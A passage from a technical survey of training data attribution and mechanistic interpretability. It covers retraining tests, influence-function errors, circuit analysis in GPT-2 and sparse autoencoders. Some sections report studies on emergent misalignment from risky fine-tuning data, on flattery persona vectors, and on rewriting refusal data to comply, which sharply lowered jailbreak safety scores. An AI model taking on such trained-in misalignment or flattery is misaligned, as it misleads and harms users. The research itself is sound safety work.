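An attribution score implies a prediction about how removing a training example, or giving it more weight, would change a model's output. Researchers can test the prediction by changing the data and retraining the model. They can also plant examples whose effect they already know and check whether a method finds them.

### Retraining on random subsets

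Removing one example at a time makes a poor test. *RL-IF* (2026), which applies attribution to reinforcement learning, points out that removing a single record often changes the final model far less than the randomness of training does. Many researchers instead use the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. It has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and retrain the model on each with several random seeds.
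2. For each subset, average the model's output on a chosen query over the seeds.
3. Predict each subset's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual averages, then average it over many queries.

Suppose the summed scores for four subsets are 5, 3, 8 and 1, and the retrained models' outputs are 2.1, 2.4, 3.0 and 1.2. The summed scores rank the subsets correctly except that they swap the middle two, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Multiplying every attribution score by ten would not change the correlation, because it depends only on the order.

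The result also depends on how noisy the retraining is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that randomness between runs pulls the score towards zero:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + noise ratio / number of seeds)

The noise ratio is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for rank correlation. The table applies it to the three test cases to show the highest correlation a perfect method could reach in each.

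| Model and data | Noise ratio | Ceiling with one seed | Ceiling with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT on a question-answering task | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With one seed, a measured correlation of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a true one of about 0.84, so a low score may be due more to noise in the test than to the method. Vary and colleagues estimate this noise from the differences between seeds and correct for it, which let them reproduce the usual five-seed score with a fifth to a half of the retraining. A separate correction for the limited number of subsets made scores from 32 subsets as accurate as scores from 96.

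### When effects do not add up

The third step assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a simple case where this fails. A model shows some behaviour only if its training data include group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. All four groups play equivalent roles, so they should get equal scores. The summed scores then predict the same result for training on groups 1 and 2 as for training on groups 1 and 3, but only groups 1 and 3 produce the behaviour.

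Near-duplicates cause a similar problem in real datasets. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that two near-duplicates may each look very helpful, although adding both helps little more than adding one. A developer who picks the examples with the highest individual scores can therefore end up with many versions of the same example.

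Their remedy adds a term for every pair of examples, based on the curvature of the target loss. Suppose this loss is (θ − 5)², training has reached θ = 4, and removing either of two similar examples would lower θ by 0.5. The slope is −2, so the ordinary formula predicts that each removal raises the loss by 1 and that removing both raises it by 2. If removing both lowers θ to 3, the loss actually rises by 3, from 1 to 4, and the extra terms account for the difference of 1.

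Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. The largest model was a small image network. The corrected scores ranked groups better in all six. When the team used scores to choose instruction data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary influence scores did worse than random choice, while the corrected ones beat the other methods on five of seven tasks. But the correction assumes that the examples' effects on the weights add up, which may fail when several documents contain the same fact.

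### Errors in the formulas

Influence functions are also derived by assuming that the best solution moves smoothly when an example's weight changes slightly. When the loss has many minima, the best solution can jump. Heo and colleagues think this instability helps explain why an earlier correction, which estimated the change in the model's parameters more precisely, did worse on nonlinear models. Even a perfect calculation may differ from the result of retraining, because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum and damping changes what the formula estimates.

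Methods that follow the training run avoid these assumptions but make other errors. Deng and colleagues measured these errors by removing an example from one training step, rerunning the remaining steps and comparing the actual change with the estimate. They separate errors caused by a formula that doesn't match the training setup from those caused by approximation and a small remainder caused by rounding and hardware. The biggest mismatch was in the optimiser, and their formula for AdamW corrects it. The table shows rank correlations between estimated and actual effects.

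| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MLP, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula was better every time, but at high learning rates it was still nearly useless. For the last few training steps of both digit networks, where little error can build up, it ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all the learning rates tested.

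The team also derived a warning signal that estimates each example's error without retraining. Its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 in the digit networks.

### Do the top examples have the right property?

A method can do well on random subsets and still mislead someone who reads its top results, because a sentence might score highly for sharing something incidental with the query. *Under the Influence* tests for this by pretraining GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that have a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun. It keeps only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Those answers should depend on the removed sentences, so a good method should rank them near the top.

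One test scored each training sentence by how much more it influenced a correct test sentence ("The boy hurt himself") than an incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself"), then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the relevant property. The best influence method reached 86% for phrases like "there are few", but at most 51% for certain word-order rules in questions and for words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. For reflexive pronouns it reached only 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%.

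Facts were harder still, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences containing both names in a fact, such as Paris and France. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences found by K-FAC, which is closely related to EK-FAC, mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame these on a normalisation step that favours short texts.

These sentences may still have had an effect, since frequent mentions of Paris could make "Paris" a more likely answer to many questions. Many of the grammar results that lacked the property were also relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy". But a developer who treats the ranking as a list of the model's sources for a fact would often be wrong.

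The factual test has its own weakness, because the Wikipedia model could apparently often get the answer from text other than the supporting sentences. Removing those sentences lowered its accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. The models were also small, and the researchers trained them with a single seed.

### Removing the top examples

Retraining a very large model hundreds of times is impractical, so *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, offers a set of invented facts as a substitute test. Researchers can also use planted data to test whether removing the training data a method identifies changes the model's behaviour.

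In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice causes emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour described earlier. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
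|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of changes in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC did barely better than removing examples at random. The activation method removed slightly fewer risky examples but left only half as much misalignment. This suggests that some risky examples probably matter more than others, though part of the gap could be due to chance.

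The methods mostly failed on ordinary data. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a midtrained Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users their feelings are valid. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples for each habit and retrained. This worked clearly better than random removal only for refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such phrases less often. Even deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

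Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, though not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in midtraining and that almost any assistant data brings them out. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible for the habits, so even a perfect ranking could not find one. They used 1% of the original fine-tuning data and trained only a small set of added weights, so full fine-tuning may give different results.

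### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

If removing examples has little effect, the scores may be wrong, or removal may be a weak way to change a model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to separate these explanations by making different changes to the same examples. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines unanswerable questions. In four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they deleted, doubled the weight of, or rewrote the answers in the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking. Each run kept the same data order.

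Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight by other amounts did not help. Rewriting the examples' answers as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as attempts to answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The table shows safety scores on two benchmarks (higher is safer) after they changed the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal most.

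| Change | HarmBench: selected | HarmBench: random | WildJailbreak: selected | WildJailbreak: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Deleted | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Double weight | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Doubling the weight of these examples should have made the model safer, but both scores fell slightly. Rewriting them as refusals raised both scores, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

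Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can help choose where to intervene even when they predict the effects of reweighting badly. Success at rewriting doesn't show that the scores are accurate causal estimates, because rewriting adds new information to the data. The method might also just pick prompts that resemble the target questions. To check this, the team selected other examples by how strongly the model represented them as unanswerable. Rewriting these to attempt an answer worked about as well as rewriting the examples chosen by influence score. Rewriting them to decline worked much less well, perhaps because many of their answers already declined.

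### Influence that changes during training

Most attribution methods give each training example a single score for the whole of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that an example's influence can rise, peak and change sign as the model learns.

One study took the deep linear network that Saxe and colleagues had studied and trained it on a small table of plants and animals. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog also improved its predictions for the sparrow. Later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse. Influence peaked as the network learned each new distinction.

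Retraining without the dog showed the same pattern. The researchers also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed the network's learning about the cat the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most.

To measure influence at a checkpoint, they sampled nearby settings of the weights and checked whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. If they do, giving one example more weight should lower the loss on the other. Singular learning theory, which treats a stage of learning as a switch between two solutions, predicts an extra contribution to this covariance during the switch:

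extra covariance = *p*(1 − *p*) × (change in loss on the first example) × (change in loss on the second)

Here *p* is the probability of the old solution. If the switch lowers both losses by 2, the extra term is 0.36 when *p* is 0.9 and reaches 1 when *p* is 0.5, so influence can peak midway through the switch. If the switch lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative and can reverse the sign of the influence. The retraining results don't depend on the theory's unproven link to gradient descent.

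Language models showed similar changes. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to grow at about step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, then began to interfere with each other as the model learned to tell them apart.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the data at chosen times. Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model whose induction heads normally formed around step 7,000. In other runs, they quadrupled the weight of tokens in repeated patterns for 500 steps. Starting this change at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form as early as step 5,000. Starting it much earlier delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. The runs had the same starting weights and data order, so the timing caused the difference,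 although the best window may vary with the random seed.

An example's influence can change during training, so a method that uses only the final weights can miss the example's earlier effect or get its sign wrong. In methods that add up influence over checkpoints, opposing effects can cancel. If an example lowers a loss by 3 early on and raises it by 3 later, its total is zero. That total may be right for the finished model, but it hides how the example helped a skill develop. Studying that development requires a separate score for each stage.

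### Which uses the evidence supports

Defenders of attribution can accept many of these failures and still argue that a ranking may be useful even when the predicted effect sizes are wrong. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which summed influence scores ranked the effects of groups well but could be badly wrong about the size of those effects. *Under the Influence* also found that, in most of its settings, sentences with the target property had more influence on average than other sentences.

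This reply is reasonable, but ranking random subsets is easier than choosing the best examples. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, and adding up scores is least reliable for groups of similar examples.

The ranking also depends on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from families based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and ranked 1,000 documents for each combination. Full rankings from different families were weakly correlated. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families,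 it passed 65% only between embedding methods and shared-word methods.

Even the pairwise figures may overstate how much the methods agree. The test fits a separate weight for each query, which can be negative, so two methods that rank documents in opposite orders can still count as predicting each other. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models to find out which rankings were right. Still, a developer who wants to replace a gradient method with something that takes less compute should not assume that keyword search is an adequate substitute.

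The evidence supports using attribution to choose examples for people to inspect or rewrite, provided they compare the results with random choice and simpler searches. It also gives some support for using attribution to select data during training. Deng and colleagues scored each candidate by its expected effect a few training steps ahead and kept the best for the next update. In four settings, this matched or beat scoring the data over a complete run and then retraining. For a small network trained on digits, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps worked best at 0.0001. This is consistent with errors building up faster when each step is larger.

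Numerical predictions are credible when researchers can replay a run exactly and remove a small random part of the data, as MAGIC does. The evidence doesn't support relying on influence scores to remove a broad behaviour from a model, or to prove that a document taught it a fact. *Under the Influence* warns that using these scores to pay authors or assign blame could lead to unfair decisions.

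## Analysing the computations inside trained models

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation that produces a model's output, whereas attribution methods connect the output to training examples. Researchers choose a behaviour they can measure, look for features or components that might be involved, and trace how these affect one another. They then change some of the network's activations and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. This last step provides causal evidence, which is needed because a network can contain information that it never uses.

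### Finding candidate features

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict whether a sentence's subject is plural, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, though later layers may not use it.

Researchers can also look at single neurons, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

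A network can fit three features into two dimensions by giving them directions 120° apart, which is an example of superposition. To read a feature's strength, it takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU unit turns the negative readings into zero. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature seems half as strong as it is. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

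Sparse autoencoders try to separate such overlapping features. An autoencoder takes a vector of activations *h*, converts it into a longer list of feature strengths *z*, and tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

rebuilt *h* = *Dz* + *c*

loss = (distance between *h* and rebuilt *h*)² + α × (penalty for active features)

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c*. Each column of *D* gives the direction of one feature. The function σ keeps the strengths nonnegative and sets most of them to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents.

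### Tracing a circuit

The best-known language-model circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model chooses a name to finish a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured the behaviour by subtracting the other name's score from the right name's score. The difference averaged 3.56, so the right name typically got about 35 times as much probability as the wrong one.

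They looked for the responsible heads using activation patching, which runs a model on one prompt while replacing some of its activations with those from another. The second prompt had three different names, so its activations contained no information about a repeated name. If patching a head lowers the score difference, that head probably carries information the task needs. They mostly used a more precise version, path patching, which changes only a head's effect on chosen later components.

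They worked backwards from the output and found three main steps:

1. Three "name mover" heads in late layers copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. They attend mostly to "Mary".
2. Four "S-inhibition" heads in the middle layers steer the name movers away from "John". When the researchers patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John".
3. Earlier heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has already occurred and signal where.

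The team also found two heads that lower the score of the names they attend to, perhaps to avoid overconfident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit by ablation, which removes a component by replacing its output with zero or an average. They used averages over prompts with three different names, rather than zeros, because later layers may depend on a head's typical output. They ablated every head outside the 26-head circuit and left the MLPs in place. The score difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so by this measure the circuit accounts for 87% of the behaviour.

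That figure does not mean the circuit contains 87% of what the model uses for the task. When the researchers removed all three name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They therefore tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit were complete, both should get worse by the same amount. For some sets of heads, the circuit's score difference and the full model's ended up as much as 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original score difference of 3.56.

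If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning "John" a third time instead gave 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have thought of these prompts without the circuit, but the analysis gave a reason to expect this failure without retraining the model or searching its data, which the methods in the previous sections cannot do.

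Newer methods trace features instead of heads, one prompt at a time. They often replace each MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the MLP using a small number of active features. Researchers can then calculate how much each feature adds to later features and to the output. If a feature with strength 2 connects to a later one with a weight of 0.5, it adds 1 to the later feature. An attribution graph shows these contributions. Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, researchers still need to test it by changing activations in the original. Most of these methods explain only one output token, so they are hard to apply to behaviour over a long answer.

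### What a circuit can miss

Most tests of a circuit focus on prompts the model answers correctly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) also tested the GPT-2 circuit on prompts the model gets wrong. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Since there were only two possible names, the circuit usually answered this second group of prompts correctly.

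The gap could be partly because the model's errors are close calls, which small changes can reverse. But it remained between errors and correct answers that were equally close. The gap did depend on the ablation method. When the ablation used activations from single prompts instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors but fewer of the correct answers.

They then searched for missing parts and added 63 more combinations of head and position. On new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, and matched slightly fewer of the correct answers. Circuits with random additions of similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. The added heads carried information about the object in the sentence, which should not affect the choice of name. When the researchers replaced what these heads read from the object with what they would have read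 from the word "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original explanation has no step that uses the object, so it could not account for these mistakes.

Very different circuits can also pass the same test. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of connections in GPT-2 that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched for another that overlapped with it as little as possible. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. They found similar pairs for other standard tasks and argue that a model can contain several mechanisms for one behaviour, all active in normal use.

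The experiments support the claim that passing such a test does not identify a unique mechanism, but it is less clear that the model normally uses both circuits. Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit therefore works in isolation but does not compensate when the first is missing.

An even smaller circuit illustrates the problem. A path of three connections, through the first MLP and a single attention head, chose the right name 86.7% of the time, although that head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found *lowering* the score of names. Without its usual inputs, the head may take a shortcut, attending about equally to every word and lowering the score of each name. "John" occurs twice, so its score would fall further, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. In the full model,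 removing any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher.

Stricter tests leave fewer rival explanations. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when the circuits only had to do the task, but 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

A single circuit for a whole task may also hide differences between prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that the circuits for individual name prompts fall into distinct clusters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit found on one example that pushed the model's output in the wrong direction on another.

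Training a transformer with few nonzero weights may make its circuits easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in such models than in ordinary ones with similar loss. Removing these circuits badly damaged performance on those tasks. But other circuits might pass the same test.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

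In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 tests of unrelated quantities give about ten false positives.

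*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. Its example uses a BERT model with random weights. The model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews contained patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. According to the paper, the standard correction should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers still give different words different activations. The probe may therefore have learned the task itself by recognising words such as "terrible", even though the network has learned nothing.

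The paper cites similar results for other methods. Sparse autoencoders find features that look meaningful in randomly initialised transformers, and circuit searches find plausible circuits in random networks. An explanation that looks sensible is therefore weak evidence that training produced the mechanism it describes.

The first remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks of the same architecture. If a probe does better on the trained network than on each of 20 random ones, the probability of that result by chance is at most 1/21, or about 4.8%. Researchers can make the comparison more specific by randomising only one layer, shuffling the labels, or using an early checkpoint. These baselines take little compute, and most require no new training.

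Comparing two circuits in a trained model against random baselines cannot show which is the real mechanism, since both may do far better than chance. The paper calls this a problem of identifiability, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Researchers need an intervention for which the explanations predict different results, because more data of the same kind won't help. If the evidence cannot separate the explanations, the paper recommends reporting every one that fits.

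*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the objection that better methods will fix these failures one by one. It replies that many fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are already statistical remedies under other names. It exempts exploratory work, which suggests hypotheses without claiming to test them.

#### Different seeds, different features

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another, and counted the two as shared if they had nearly the same direction. The autoencoders shared 30% of their features for a large autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, and 42%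 for a smaller one on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features appeared in only one autoencoder, and some of these had clear interpretations.

The features from one autoencoder are therefore an incomplete list of what a model represents. But in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) show that the missing features matter less than you would expect from their number. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on activations from GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found a lower rate, probably because their autoencoders were larger and their definition of a match was stricter.

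Most features were either stable, reappearing nearly every time, or unstable, reappearing almost never. Removing the stable features harmed the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly made up for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

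As a group, unstable features cover nearly the same region of activation space in every autoencoder, so they aren't pure noise, but each autoencoder divides the region differently. Similarly, any position on a map can be described using north and east, or using northeast and northwest, though the two systems share no axis. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from features that had appeared under many seeds. The new autoencoders were more stable than ordinary ones and reconstructed the activations about as well.

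#### New data, new models

An explanation can also depend on the dataset used to find it. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT in which neurons and directions seemed to represent simple concepts, partly because the datasets were narrow. They recommend testing an explanation on new kinds of data where the proposed mechanism should still work but obvious shortcuts should fail.

The prompts that repeated both names are a test of this kind, and the GPT-2 circuit only partly passed. The model made the expected mistakes, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original explanation did not cover.

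Researchers should also repeat an analysis on other models. Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine only one model, often at a single checkpoint. They cite research in which a mechanism stayed broadly the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the components implementing it kept changing. A description of the mechanism may therefore apply to a new training run even when a list of the attention heads involved does not.

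### Predicting the effect of training data with persona vectors

Analysing a model's internals can help developers choose training data. One method uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how to find one from a written description of the trait. An automated procedure collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then averages the model's activations over each group. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

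Suppose the activations had only two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for ordinary ones. The difference is (2, 0), so flattery lies along the first dimension. If the activations for an answer in the training data are (2.5, 4), and those for the model's own answer to the same prompt are (1.2, 3), the training answer lies 1.3 further in the direction of flattery. Training on many such answers should make the model more flattering.

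This comparison is the "projection difference" that Kowal and colleagues used for attribution. Their retraining experiments showed that such measures work well when the harmful examples resemble the trait, but can fail on data such as wrong answers to mathematics problems.

Developers can also add the vector to a model's activations to strengthen the trait, subtract it to suppress the trait, or measure activations along it to detect changes in the model's character. Subtracting the vector may counteract an unwanted effect of fine-tuning, but it leaves the changed weights in place, so Biderman and colleagues would presumably consider it another repair after the fact.

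### Mechanisms left over from early training

Knowing what a component does in a trained model can give the wrong idea of why it exists. For example, image classifiers contain neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as a particular breed of dog. Studies found that removing these neurons, or training a network to have fewer of them, did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy. The neurons had earlier seemed important to a model's performance because they were easy to interpret.

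To find out why such neurons form at all, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed them through the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and *r* is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5. One that responds only to a single class scores 1.

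In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and fell over the next few. Removing selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. In the finished network, removing them from these layers did less damage than removing neurons at random. Neurons in the last layers stayed selective and important throughout training.

The researchers then added a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. Applying it from the start made the network much less accurate, but applying it from the second pass onwards hardly changed accuracy. So the network needs something that happens during the first pass, and the selective neurons in the finished model are largely left over from it.

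Ranadive and colleagues suspect that these neurons provide a crude early solution. At that stage, the network's first and last layers represent images in similar ways, so later layers may reuse simple class signals from earlier ones. The experiments cover only image classifiers and do not test this explanation directly. A strong penalty at the start might also harm training in other ways.

Someone analysing only the finished network would have found neurons that are easy to interpret and mostly unnecessary, with no sign that they had once mattered. Different training histories can even produce exactly the same network. In the earlier model with two weights, training from (0, 0) and from (3, 3) both end at (1, 1), so no analysis of the final weights could recover the starting point.

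GPT-2 has backup heads, which take over when other attention heads are disabled. Wang and colleagues suggest that they result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours networks with spare parts. Patching and ablation can show this behaviour in the trained model, but testing whether dropout caused it would require training the model again without dropout.

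## Experiments that change the architecture

Researchers can study architecture by training two designs on the same data with the same budget. Such comparisons are hard to keep fair, because two networks with the same number of weights can need very different amounts of computation, and a learning rate that suits one may be bad for the other.

In 2022, Zhuang Liu and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. They used a training recipe like that of Swin, a newer transformer that needs about as much computation. ResNet-50's score on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. Swin scored 81.3%, so about half the original gap came from the training. The team then modernised ResNet-50's design step by step, for example with larger filters and fewer nonlinear operations, while keeping computation similar. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, scored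 about 82%.

### Different architectures, similar results

Convolutional networks also perform about as well as transformers at a much larger scale. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind pretrained a family of them on about 4 billion labelled images and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The best reached 90.4% accuracy, and the family matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute.

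A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. If the steps add no further randomness, the starting noise determines the image a given model produces. Huijie Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that convolutional and transformer models trained on the same data often turn the same noise into nearly the same picture.

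An image-generating model that fitted its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so a model that generates new images must depart from the perfect fit. With enough data, models trained on different images can depart from it in a similar way. Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on separate sets of photographs. With few photographs, each network memorised its own set. With about 100,000, the two networks generated almost the same images, although they had no training image in common.

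Different networks may also come to represent the world more similarly as they get better, an idea that Minyoung Huh and colleagues named the "Platonic representation hypothesis" in 2024. One of their tests compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's own caption. The score was the fraction of items that appeared on both lists. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16. This is far above the 0.01 or so that two unrelated models would score with 1,000 items, though still far from full agreement, which would score 1.

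In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Wider networks can score higher on common similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to score high by chance. The team corrected for this by shuffling the items in one model and checking how high the scores still went. After the correction, measures of the overall arrangement of items showed little convergence, but models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. So there is decent evidence that larger models agree about which items are similar, but much less evidence that they share the same overall arrangement.

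### Where the architecture puts features

Networks with similar outputs can be organised differently inside. The later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, split into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that related features tend to gather in the same branch. In one layer, features for animals facing left and animals facing right sit mainly in the branch with 5 × 5 filters. Both feed into a feature for animal faces in the next layer, which is also mainly in the 5 × 5 branch. The wiring doesn't force this, because each branch receives the outputs of every branch in the layer before.

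Much of the evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons, also came from InceptionV1. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* had already suggested in 2020 that some neurons in the earliest layers were messy because the gradient didn't reach them well during training. InceptionV1 is older than batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which both make deep networks easier to train.

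### "Neural networks are already clean"

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons are hard to interpret. When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He has since retrained the network with the same size and training data, but with later architectural improvements that were introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reports in *推翻一切！* (2026) that modern designs such as ConvNeXt reach a similar figure.

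The tools for examining neurons have also improved, which complicates the comparison with the older figure. Researchers often study a neuron by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible, and the older methods could add misleading details to these images. But Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers were still messy, so better tools can't explain the whole improvement.

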